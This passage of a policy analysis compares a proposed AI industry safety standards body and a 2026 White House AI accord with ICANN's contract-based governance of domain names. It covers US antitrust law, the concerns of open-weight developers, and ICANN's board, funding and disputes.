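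The agreement fills a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its wording. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
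2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk. This is a wider group than SAFA's founders, and it includes two of the most prominent opponents of a new regulator, probably because the agreement leaves each company in charge of its own checks. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products, which is close to what the signed text says. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common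 auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

On 3 December, members of the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, met representatives of the companies to settle some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarizes the White House statement. The list of companies includes SpaceX instead of Musk's xAI, which the September reports named.

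| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the agreement easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. However, the auditors will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they are supposed to examine. SAFA is also unlikely to have accredited anyone by then, so the companies will probably choose their auditors without it. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sees this freedom as an advantage because it avoids the faults of government licensing, though it also lets a company pick a lenient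 auditor.

The agreement is voluntary, but the Cato Institute notes that publishing the promises could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against a company that breaks them. The FTC can pursue businesses that deceive the public, so it could easily bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. A case about whether a company's controls were "robust" would be much harder, because the signatories did not define the term. The FTC could not use this approach against companies that never signed, because they did not make these promises.

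The same vagueness could harm the companies. The Cato Institute objects that the text does not specify what the government may do to a signatory, and gives the export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of what could happen. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has said that the government will not just wait for companies to report that they have done the work. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors report to corporate boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. The task force has not yet decided how officials would verify it.

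### Why Amodei wants a law as well

Amodei is helping to build SAFA, but he doesn't think such a body is enough. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who is wise but takes a whole day to say hello. TechCentral reports that he wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's body would gain that power only in its second stage, and only if the government agreed to it.

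In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan: each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Because legislation takes time, he supported having companies work on voluntary standards in parallel with it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies had begun discussing a standards body before the essay appeared.

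Amodei's second essay on the subject, published on 30 November, listed five principles for legislation. They include independently audited risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. He also opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied with AI legislation. He said of the approach behind SAFA that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

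The speed limit would work through a waiting period. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile commentary, says Anthropic already bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from doing research on future models for 14 days after its training ends, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Hassabis's 30-day review would delay a model's public release but leave the company free to use it in-house, including for research on future models.

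Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, Anthropic's partner in SAFA, had meanwhile released four frontier models since mid-October. These releases show why a company would rather slow down together with its rivals than alone, though they don't show that Anthropic was wrong to wait.

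Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator similar to the agency Amodei wants. It would sit in the Commerce Department and have a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
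- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how quickly capabilities grow.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. SAFA could therefore operate for well over a year before a public regulator was ready, and its early standards might become the starting point for the law. Companies therefore have a reason to take part, and who writes the standards matters to everyone else too.

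### What US antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking whether the companies had good motives. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

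Courts usually judge safety standards under the rule of reason, because a good standard helps buyers compare products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably agree to run the same test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, provided the evidence supported the test and each company still decided for itself when to release a model. An agreement not to release models before June would be far riskier legally, because it would look like competitors holding back output. Most of the tasks planned for SAFA resemble the shared test, but Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are closer to the agreed delay.

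The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 lets a standards body limit its antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it follows open procedures and notifies the federal antitrust agencies. The Act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. Three Supreme Court decisions show what can go wrong.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a non-profit society that writes safety codes for boilers. Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer, who sat on the relevant subcommittee, helped draft a question to the society about such devices. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply implying they were unsafe, and the manufacturer's sales staff used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Court held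 the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it. SAFA would face the same danger if an OpenAI engineer used a SAFA committee to cast doubt on a competitor's model.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a company wanted the National Electrical Code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A private association writes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel companies claimed the antitrust exemption for lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because they had manipulated a private vote in which they had an economic interest. SAFA's members therefore could not defend a rigged standard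 on the grounds that Congress might later adopt it.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a board with official status. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and it sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board claimed the states' immunity from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The decision concerns state agencies, so it applies to SAFA only by analogy, but it suggests that the White House's request for common standards would give the companies little protection unless someone in government supervised the result.

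In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss such coordination. An informal promise from the White House would not be enough, because private companies and state attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, which only an act of Congress could reliably stop.

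For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. The respondents mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Their most common answer was that existing law can handle genuine cooperation on safety, but that guidance from the agencies would help. One thought that a standards organisation could work within the current rules. Others recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. SAFA could ask for one before its launch, though a favourable letter would not prevent a rival from suing.

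One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, and cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

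The waiver matters less for SAFA than the debate about it suggests. The companies can write tests, report incidents and accredit auditors under existing law if their procedures are fair. They need new law to agree on a slower pace. Amodei's proposal that Congress set the waiting period would avoid that problem, because each company would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with its competitors. Andrew Ferguson is an obvious person for the companies to ask for guidance, because he is chairman of the FTC and also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

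### Would SAFA shut out smaller and open-weight developers?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call, whose commitments also include outside evaluation, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as hostility to all safety rules.

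Part of the concern is that a month of outside tests, a compliance team and an annual audit would be a small expense for Google but a large one for a company with a single model and a few months' cash. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, made a related criticism of Amodei's proposed speed limit, arguing that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out.

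Hassabis's proposal addresses some of this. It exempts start-ups and academic systems, reserves a board seat for the open-source community, and applies the tests only to frontier models. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to have it tested. The reported plan for SAFA also leaves Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, so they avoid the cost for now.

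But it does not give them a vote. SAFA's founders would decide what counts as a frontier model and what the tests measure, so a company whose next model crossed the threshold would face rules written by its competitors. Meta's lack of a vote is partly its own choice, because Zuckerberg objects to industry-wide coordination, but smaller developers have had less choice. The White House agreement has a similar defect, since the Cato Institute notes that smaller companies had no say in it either.

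A company that keeps its model on its own machines can repair a fault after release or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but an open-weight developer can do neither once it has published the weights. If SAFA required every frontier developer to be able to withdraw a model, it would in effect ban open-weight release at the frontier, and the three founders would lose some of their cheapest competition.

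There is still a serious safety argument for treating open-weight models strictly. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, the harm would be the same whether its developer was large or small, and the developer could not withdraw the weights once they were published. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, disagrees, arguing that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. His view is more plausible for software flaws, which many defenders can find and repair, than for biological weapons, where a defence may take years to develop.

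SAFA could reduce the suspicion by publishing its thresholds and the evidence for them, giving open-weight developers votes on the standards that affect them, and letting an outside panel hear appeals. These steps would also help it in an antitrust case, because courts look at whether a standards body treated competitors fairly. A lawsuit alone would be a slow remedy for a developer that SAFA had excluded. The Supreme Court ruled in Hydrolevel's case eleven years after the 1971 letter that damaged the company's business.

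## How does ICANN make binding rules without being a government?

ICANN is a private Californian non-profit with no regulatory powers from any government. But a company that sells domain names would lose most of its business if it broke with ICANN, whereas an AI developer that left SAFA would not. ICANN's power over domain name sellers comes from the way the internet finds an address.

### Names, registries and the single root

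A domain name is the readable part of an internet address, such as example.org. Computers locate each other by number, so software has to convert the name into a number, working from right to left. It first queries a root server for the location of the .org directory. That directory lists the machines responsible for example.org, and one of those machines supplies the number. Internet providers store recent answers, so most visits skip the first step, but all the answers still depend on the root.

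The root zone is the list at the top of the domain name system. It has one entry for each top-level domain (.org, .com, .de and so on), and each entry identifies the servers that hold that domain's directory. An organisation called a registry runs each directory. Registrars sell names to the public and pass the details to the registry, so a buyer may never hear of the registry.

Suppose two organisations each published a root and assigned .shop to different registries. Both registries could sell bakery.shop, and customers who typed that address would reach one bakery or the other depending on their internet provider. An email containing a bank statement could go to a stranger. Anyone can publish a second root, but its names work only for people whose computers consult it. Businesses therefore have little reason to buy those names, and users have little reason to switch from the root that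 everyone else already uses.

ICANN coordinates the contents of the root zone, but separate organisations run most of the root servers. Its power therefore also depends on those organisations continuing to publish that zone.

### The chain of contracts

Nobody can find a top-level domain that is missing from the root, so a company that wants to run one as a registry has to sign an agreement with ICANN. Registrars have to sign one too, because they need access to the registries. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013) notes that ICANN has "ordinarily required" registries under contract to use ICANN-accredited registrars. These agreements cover "generic" domains such as .com and .shop, but not national domains such as .de.

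The most important clause in a registrar's contract with ICANN requires it to follow every "consensus policy" in force when it signs and every one that ICANN adopts later, as long as ICANN follows its own procedures and keeps to an agreed range of subjects. Law Insider's *Procedures for Establishment or Revision of Specifications and Policies*, from a collection of contract clauses, reproduces the text. Law Insider's *Compliance with Consensus Policies and Temporary Policies* finds the equivalent promise for registries in 2,094 contracts. Companies normally know the terms of a contract when they sign it, but here they agree to obey future rules, including ones they will argue against, so the contract works much like legislation.

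Few companies would accept such a promise without limits. Under a draft specification that ICANN (2013) published for registrars, a consensus policy may not set the price of a registrar's services, change the fees that registrars pay to ICANN, or alter the terms for renewing or ending their agreements. It also may not weaken ICANN's duty to treat registrars fairly and work openly. These limits cover the terms on which a registrar would be most exposed if ICANN or other registrars acted against it.

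Changing the contract requires the registrars' approval. One way to approve a change is by a vote in which a majority of voting registrars agree and those in favour manage about two-thirds of all registered names. To limit the influence of the largest registrars, no group of companies under common ownership can count for more names than the fifth-largest group has. If the largest group managed 60 million names and the fifth-largest managed 8 million, the largest would count as 8 million. An AI body could use a similar cap to stop one or two developers from controlling a vote.

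The contracts also work across borders. A registrar in Nairobi signs the same standard agreement as one in Arizona, so ICANN does not need a treaty with Kenya to bind the Nairobi company. National law still applies to both companies and can force ICANN to change its rules. The 2013 agreement required registrars to publish each customer's name and postal address, but it allowed a consensus policy to limit that disclosure where statutes restricted it.

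### Who sits on the board

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set the board at sixteen voting directors. Most come from a nominating committee or from the three "supporting organisations", which develop policy.

| Who chooses the director | Voting seats |
|---|---|
| Nominating Committee | 8 |
| Address Supporting Organization, which deals with internet numbers | 2 |
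| Country-Code Names Supporting Organization, for national domains | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization, for domains such as .com | 2 |
| At-Large Community, for individual internet users | 1 |
| ICANN's president, who has a seat by virtue of the job | 1 |

Registries and registrars, the companies that ICANN regulates, together choose only one director directly, through their half of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). The GNSO also sends seven delegates to the Nominating Committee, including one from the registries and one from the registrars. Five more delegates represent individual users, and others come from technical and governmental groups. The regulated companies therefore cannot take over the board just by voting together.

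Directors must act in ICANN's interests rather than represent the group that nominated them, and they cannot vote on matters in which they have a direct and material financial interest. They serve three-year terms and can serve no more than three in a row. Each of five world regions must have at least one director, and none may have more than five, not counting the president. Serving government officials cannot be directors.

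Governments take part through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which is open to every national government. Three other committees advise on security, the root servers, and the interests of individual users. None of the four can act for ICANN, but government advice is harder for the board to reject. If the governments adopt a position without formal objection from any member, the board can reject it only if at least 60 percent of its members vote to do so. The board must then look for a compromise with the governments and, if they can't find one, explain why it rejected the advice.

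This privilege raises the voting hurdle by only one vote. To act against unanimous government advice, the board needs 60 percent of its sixteen directors, or ten votes, and it already needs nine to adopt any policy that substantially affects third parties. The board's duty to negotiate and give reasons probably matters more, because it lets governments delay a decision and makes it embarrassing to ignore them. A single government can also deprive the others of this privilege by objecting.

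### From a proposal to a binding rule

The Generic Names Supporting Organization makes the rules that bind registrars. Its council votes in two houses. One has seven votes: three for registries, three for registrars, and one for a Nominating Committee appointee. The other has thirteen: six for commercial internet users, six for non-commercial users, and one for another appointee.

Suppose customers complain that registrars are slow to transfer their records when they switch to a competitor, and some council members propose a five-day limit. The proposal can go ahead because ICANN's 2013 draft listed the transfer of registration data as a subject for consensus policies.

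1. The council asks for a report on the problem. This takes more than a quarter of the votes in each house (two of seven and four of thirteen) or a majority in either one.
2. The council opens a formal policy process and approves a charter for the team that will run it. Each step needs more than a third of both houses, or more than two-thirds of one.
3. The team works through the proposal and writes a final report with its recommendations.
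4. The council votes on the recommendations. Where a contract requires a two-thirds vote as proof of consensus, a new obligation on companies needs a "supermajority". The council can reach one with two-thirds of each house, or with three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other.
5. The board publishes the proposed policy at least 21 days before acting. It takes comments from the public and asks for the governments' opinion if the rule affects public policy. To adopt the rule, nine directors have to vote for it, and the board must publish its reasons and each director's vote.
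6. The five-day limit now binds every accredited registrar under the contract it has already signed, whether or not the registrar supported it.

The voting rules let registries and registrars together block a rule that everyone else wants, but neither group can block one alone. Any supermajority needs at least four of the seven votes in their house, and the two groups hold six of them. The registries' three votes, the appointee's vote and ten votes from the other house would be enough to bind the registrars even if all three of their representatives objected.

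Civil society is in a weaker position because the non-commercial group cannot block a rule by itself. It has six of the council's twenty votes, twice the 15 percent share that Mueller and Yoo worried about, but a rule could pass over its opposition with six votes from the first house and the votes of all the commercial members and the appointee in the second. Commercial users cannot block a rule alone either. But registries, registrars and commercial users together hold twelve votes, so businesses have a majority of the council even though the companies under contract do not.

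### What happens to a registrar that refuses

A registrar in Nairobi that ignored the five-day limit would breach its contract. ICANN could demand that it comply and, if it still refused, end its accreditation. The registrar would then lose the right to add or renew names in the registries' databases, so it would have almost nothing left to sell in generic domains. It could still sell names in Kenya's national domain, .ke, if the organisation in charge of .ke allowed it.

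The registrar's customers would keep their domain names, which would move to another registrar under ICANN's policies. The threat is believable because ICANN can punish the company without taking thousands of unrelated websites offline.

It would be much harder for ICANN to punish a registry through the root zone. If it removed .shop because the registry had broken a rule, every .shop website would eventually stop working. Replacing the company that runs the registry is less destructive, and the registrar agreement helps make this possible. Within ten days of a request, registrars must supply the data needed to rebuild a registry's database, including when a different company takes over. The bylaws normally forbid ICANN to compete as a registry or registrar, but it may take whatever steps are necessary to keep the internet running if one collapses. ICANN's strongest sanction is therefore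 to replace a company without disrupting its customers.

### Who pays

ICANN gets most of its funding from fees paid by registries and registrars, which rise with the number of domain names registered, renewed or transferred. The trade news site Domain Incite, in its coverage of ICANN's draft budget for the 2027 financial year, reports that ICANN expected $161.4 million for its operations in the year to June 2026, compared with the $149.8 million it had budgeted. ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026) confirms that funding exceeded the budget over the first ten months of that year.

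cctld.ru, the website of the organisation that coordinates Russia's national domain, attributes the whole $161.4 million to domain transactions. On that account, practically all of ICANN's operating money comes through the companies under contract. The same forecast has 187.5 million transactions in older domains such as .com and 43.1 million in newer ones, so ICANN receives about 70 cents for each transaction on average. Roughly four-fifths of the transactions are in the older domains.

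ICANN can raise its fees when it needs to. After a year of flat income and a promise to balance its books by June 2025, it charged registries more from January 2025 and registrars more from July, according to its *FY26 Budget* (2025). The budget describes these increases as a way to sustain existing work, with no new activity planned. ICANN decided against another increase for the 2027 financial year because registrations had grown faster than expected. It raised its income forecast again before the board adopted the final budget on 3 May 2026, but left planned spending unchanged.

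ICANN has less reason than most fee-funded bodies to be lenient with the companies that pay it. A registrar that left would lose access to the registries, and its customers would keep paying fees through a competitor. But ICANN still depends on the market as a whole, so a rule that made domain names harder to buy, such as a strict identity check, would reduce its income as well as the companies'.

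### The end of American stewardship

Until 2016, ICANN maintained the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department did not write domain-name policy, but it could have given the work to another organisation, which made ICANN answerable to one government. The 2013 registrar agreement still reflected this by providing for a registry to operate under a contract with the US government if its contract with ICANN ended.

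The Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN lapse on 1 October 2016, and ICANN's new bylaws took effect the same day. ICANN's affiliate PTI now maintains the root zone's records under a contract with ICANN. A committee of PTI's customers monitors the service, which also undergoes periodic reviews. The bylaws set out a process that could end with ICANN moving the work elsewhere. These arrangements replaced the American government's power to choose another contractor.

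The bylaws also had to provide someone who could overrule the board. They created the Empowered Community, a Californian non-profit association with five members: the three supporting organisations, the Governmental Advisory Committee and the committee for individual users. It has no staff or property, and exists only to use its powers over ICANN. It can:

- appoint and remove individual directors other than the president, or remove all of them at once;
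- reject budgets, operating plans and strategic plans;
- reject changes to ordinary bylaws, and withhold the approval that changes to fundamental bylaws require;
- start a formal complaint against ICANN, or take it to court.

Of these powers, the one over fundamental bylaws is the strongest for routine use. The board can change an ordinary bylaw unless the community objects in time, but it needs the community's approval to change a fundamental one. Most of the bylaws are ordinary, according to a draft guide from ICANN (2025). Both procedures were used in 2026. In May, ICANN's general counsel, Jeffrey (2026), notified the community of an ordinary amendment that it could reject. In July, the Empowered Community (2026) approved fundamental amendments that the board had adopted two months earlier, including changes to the rules for PTI's customer committee.

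The community can reject ICANN's budget. ICANN (2026) announced that its budget for the 2027 financial year would take effect on 1 July unless the community raised a petition. If the community rejected a budget, ICANN could keep operating under a caretaker budget, so the dispute would not shut down the DNS root.

Using these powers takes time and broad agreement. For one approval in late 2024, discussion could last up to 30 days, followed by 21 days for a decision, according to the Number Resource Organization (2024), which represents the regional bodies that distribute internet numbers. Some decisions need the support of four of the five members, and a member may have its own high threshold for giving support. For example, the Generic Names Supporting Organization can support removing the whole board only if a supermajority of its council agrees.

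If other members of the community want to challenge a board decision based largely on unanimous government advice, the Governmental Advisory Committee loses its vote on the challenge, so governments cannot use the community to protect a decision they brought about. A challenge that would otherwise need four votes then needs only three, provided no more than one of the remaining members objects.

The weakness of this arrangement is its reliance on insiders. Most of the organisations that can remove directors also choose them, and several make the policies that the directors approve. The Empowered Community can stop a board that ignores all of these organisations, but it offers less protection to someone outside ICANN harmed by a decision they all support.

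### How someone can challenge a decision

A person or company harmed by a decision can first ask the board to reconsider it. An ombudsman usually reviews the request, a committee of directors makes a recommendation, and the full board must decide within 135 days. This is a cheap way to correct a mistake, but the board is still judging its own conduct.

Suppose a company applies to run a new top-level domain, several governments object, and the board rejects the application. If the company believes the board treated it differently from similar applicants without good cause, which the bylaws forbid, it can take the dispute outside ICANN through the Independent Review Process.

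The bylaws encourage both sides to try to settle first. If the company refuses to try in good faith and later loses, it must pay ICANN's legal costs. If they don't settle, the company files a claim with an outside arbitration provider and must show that the alleged breach directly harmed it. It can ask for an emergency order to stop ICANN from acting in the meantime, but the test for one is strict.

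Three panellists hear the case. The company and ICANN choose one each, and those two choose the third. All three should come from a standing panel of at least seven legal experts who are independent of ICANN, though outsiders can be appointed as a fallback. The three examine the facts afresh, but they cannot replace the board's reasonable business judgement with their own. They should decide within six months, and either side then has 60 days to appeal to the full standing panel.

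The decision is public, and ICANN has agreed in advance to treat it as binding. The board must say publicly whether it will comply. If it refuses, the company can ask a court to enforce the decision without arguing the case again. ICANN pays the administrative costs, including the panellists, while each side normally pays its own lawyers. A small charity might be unable to afford those legal fees, and the bylaws only commit ICANN to look for ways to help.

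The panel mainly decides whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws, so a claimant who argues only that a policy is unwise will lose. The process also excludes disputes about who should run a national domain and disputes about internet numbers. The Empowered Community can use it to challenge the result of a policy process only if the supporting organisation that approved the policy agrees.

### What ICANN leaves to others

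ICANN has authority only over the system of names and numbers. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate the services that use domain names, or the content they carry, outside that mission. If bakery.shop started selling counterfeit medicine, the police or a court could act against the seller, and national law might require a registrar or hosting company to help. ICANN could not decide which medicines people may sell online or write a general code of conduct for websites.

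The limits of ICANN's mission are somewhat flexible. ICANN may enforce "public interest commitments" that a company has accepted in its contract, as long as they serve that mission. Nobody can challenge registry and registrar agreements already in force on 1 October 2016, or renewals on the same terms, for exceeding the mission. These agreements may therefore keep rules that ICANN might not be allowed to adopt as new policy.

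ICANN also does not compensate people who suffer harm online. A customer who loses money to a fraudulent .shop site would have to pursue the seller, or perhaps another company involved, under national law. The Independent Review Process would not help, because it deals with ICANN's own conduct, and the bylaws do not list awarding damages among a panel's powers. The 2013 agreement required registrars to carry insurance, but ICANN's board waived that requirement from September 2015.

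## Where has ICANN failed, and what was done about it?

Much of the evidence about ICANN's failures comes from its Independent Review Process, because the outside panels question witnesses and publish their reasons. Panels have found several times that ICANN broke its own rules, but the companies that won often did not get what they had asked for. In the worst crisis, at Africa's address registry, a national court, rather than a panel, made the decisions.

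### Giving way to governments

In 2004 ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN's board voted 6 to 3 in June 2005 to negotiate a contract. Two months later the US Commerce Department, which could still take the root-zone work away from ICANN, asked for a delay and mentioned almost 6,000 letters of protest. Other governments objected too. In March 2007 the board rejected the application 9 to 5, partly because it doubted that the pornography industry supported it.

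ICM brought the first case that a review panel decided. In *ICM Registry v. ICANN* (2010), two of the three panellists concluded that the board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met this condition, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with ICANN's duty to apply its policies neutrally and fairly. Panel decisions were only advisory at the time, but the board approved .xxx in March 2011, even though the governments' committee had told it that the domain had no active support within the committee.

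The dispute over .africa went less well for the company that complained. DotConnectAfrica, led by Sophia Bekele, applied for the domain in 2012, as did a South African registry backed by the African Union. In April 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and a committee of the board followed the advice in June. In *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. ICANN* (2015), the advisory committee's former chair testified that it had given no reasons for its objection. The panel held that ICANN should have investigated before accepting the objection, and told ICANN to resume evaluating the application.

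The panel could not award the domain, however. An applicant for the name of a continent needed support from at least 60 percent of that continent's governments, and ICANN's evaluators decided in 2016 that DotConnectAfrica did not have it. The South African registry's .africa entered the root in February 2017. DotConnectAfrica also sued in California and lost, because it had told the review panel that it had no right to go to court and could not then argue the opposite. Bekele's allegations of misconduct by ICANN's staff remain untested because, as she complains in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, the ruling kept her evidence from reaching a trial.

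*Out of Our Domain* (Salchak, 2021), a student research project, examined two disputes over domain names. It found that ICANN tends to defer to states even when this breaks its own rules, but that its accountability mechanisms can make it reverse the decision. The .xxx case fits both parts of this finding. In the .africa case, the panel reversed ICANN's deference, but the governments still prevailed because the rules for continental names gave them the final decision.

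### Higher prices for .org

The non-profit Public Interest Registry runs .org, the domain that many charities use. Until 2019 its contract with ICANN limited price increases to 10 percent a year. ICANN proposed removing the limit, which would bring the contract into line with those for newer domains. Nearly all of the more than 3,200 public comments opposed the change. ICANN's staff still signed the new contract on 30 June 2019, after consulting the directors in private and without a public vote of the board.

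ICANN had no direct financial reason to want higher domain name prices, since its fees depend on the number of transactions, not their price. Its staff probably just preferred a standard contract. But the people who would pay the higher prices were not a party to the contract negotiation.

Namecheap, a registrar that buys .org names wholesale and resells them, challenged ICANN before a panel. In *Namecheap v. ICANN* (2022), the panel found that ICANN had breached its duties of openness. It recommended that the board study whether price limits would serve the public and consider raising the matter with the registries. It did not restore the limits. Few of the charities could have paid for more than two years of litigation, so they had to rely on a company that shared their interest in low prices.

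### The attempt to sell .org

In November 2019, less than five months after the price limit ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell its Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society is a non-profit that promotes internet access and standards. ICANN had to approve the change of control.

ICANN first treated the sale mainly as a contractual matter and asked both sides for more information. Charities protested outside its Los Angeles office in January 2020. That month California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises non-profits in the state, asked ICANN for documents. On 15 April he wrote to ICANN, urging it to reject the sale and warning that his office would take whatever action it needed to protect the non-profit community.

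The board refused its consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that had to earn a return for investors, and to the $360 million of debt the registry would carry. These facts had been available for months, so the attorney general's letter probably made a difference. He had a legal basis for intervening only because ICANN is a Californian charity. An AI body would need a public official in a similar position, and whether it had one would depend on where its founders incorporated it and in what legal form.

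### Years of delay over .web

Several companies wanted .web, which they expected to compete with .com. ICANN auctioned it in July 2016, and a small company called Nu Dotco won with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, turned out to have funded the bid in return for Nu Dotco's promise to transfer the domain to it. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this secret arrangement broke the auction rules. ICANN was in an awkward position because it received the auction proceeds.

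Afilias began a panel case in 2018. In *Afilias v. ICANN* (2021), the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving towards a contract with Nu Dotco without deciding whether the company had followed the rules. The panel sent that question back to the board and awarded Afilias $450,000 towards its legal costs. The board ruled in Nu Dotco's favour in 2023, and the losing side began a second panel case. Seven years after the auction, no customer had been able to buy a .web name, so Verisign had not had to compete with .web.

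Delay can do more damage when the harm is already happening. A Stimson Center commentary on ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin describes the argument over domain-name abuse, which ICANN's working groups have discussed for years. Fraudsters register names that resemble those of banks, use them briefly, and can replace them in minutes. Some participants want ICANN to do more against them, while others fear that a wider role would lead to censorship.

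### The public directory and European privacy law

Anyone could once look up the name, postal address, email and telephone number of a domain's owner in a public directory called WHOIS. Police, trademark lawyers, security researchers and spammers all used it heavily. European data protection authorities warned in 2003 that publishing these details raised legal problems. ICANN's participants argued for years about how much to publish without reaching a lasting agreement, because trademark owners wanted more disclosure and privacy groups wanted less.

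The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation ended the stalemate. From 25 May 2018, a registrar that obeyed ICANN's contract risked breaking the law and being fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. On 17 May, eight days before the deadline, ICANN's board adopted an emergency rule that let registrars hide most personal data.

ICANN still wanted registrars to collect details of technical and administrative contacts. When EPAG, a German registrar, stopped doing so, ICANN asked a court in Bonn for an injunction. The court refused within a week, because ICANN had not shown it needed the extra data. The permanent policy that replaced the emergency rule took full effect only in August 2025. Frontier developers could face the same conflict between contract and law if a self-governing body required them to share records of user conversations after an incident.

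### AFRINIC: a registry fights its own member

ICANN distributes IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, in bulk to five regional registries, which pass them on to network operators in their regions. AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, has been the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean since 2005. IPv4 addresses, the older type, are scarce, and businesses now lease and trade them, but AFRINIC still allocates them according to need, for use in its region.

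In CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, the consultant Emmanuel Vitus traces the dispute between AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. Starting in July 2013, AFRINIC issued the company four blocks containing 6,291,456 IP addresses. In a letter of 10 March 2021, AFRINIC accused the company of breaching its registration agreement, and it later moved to take the addresses back.

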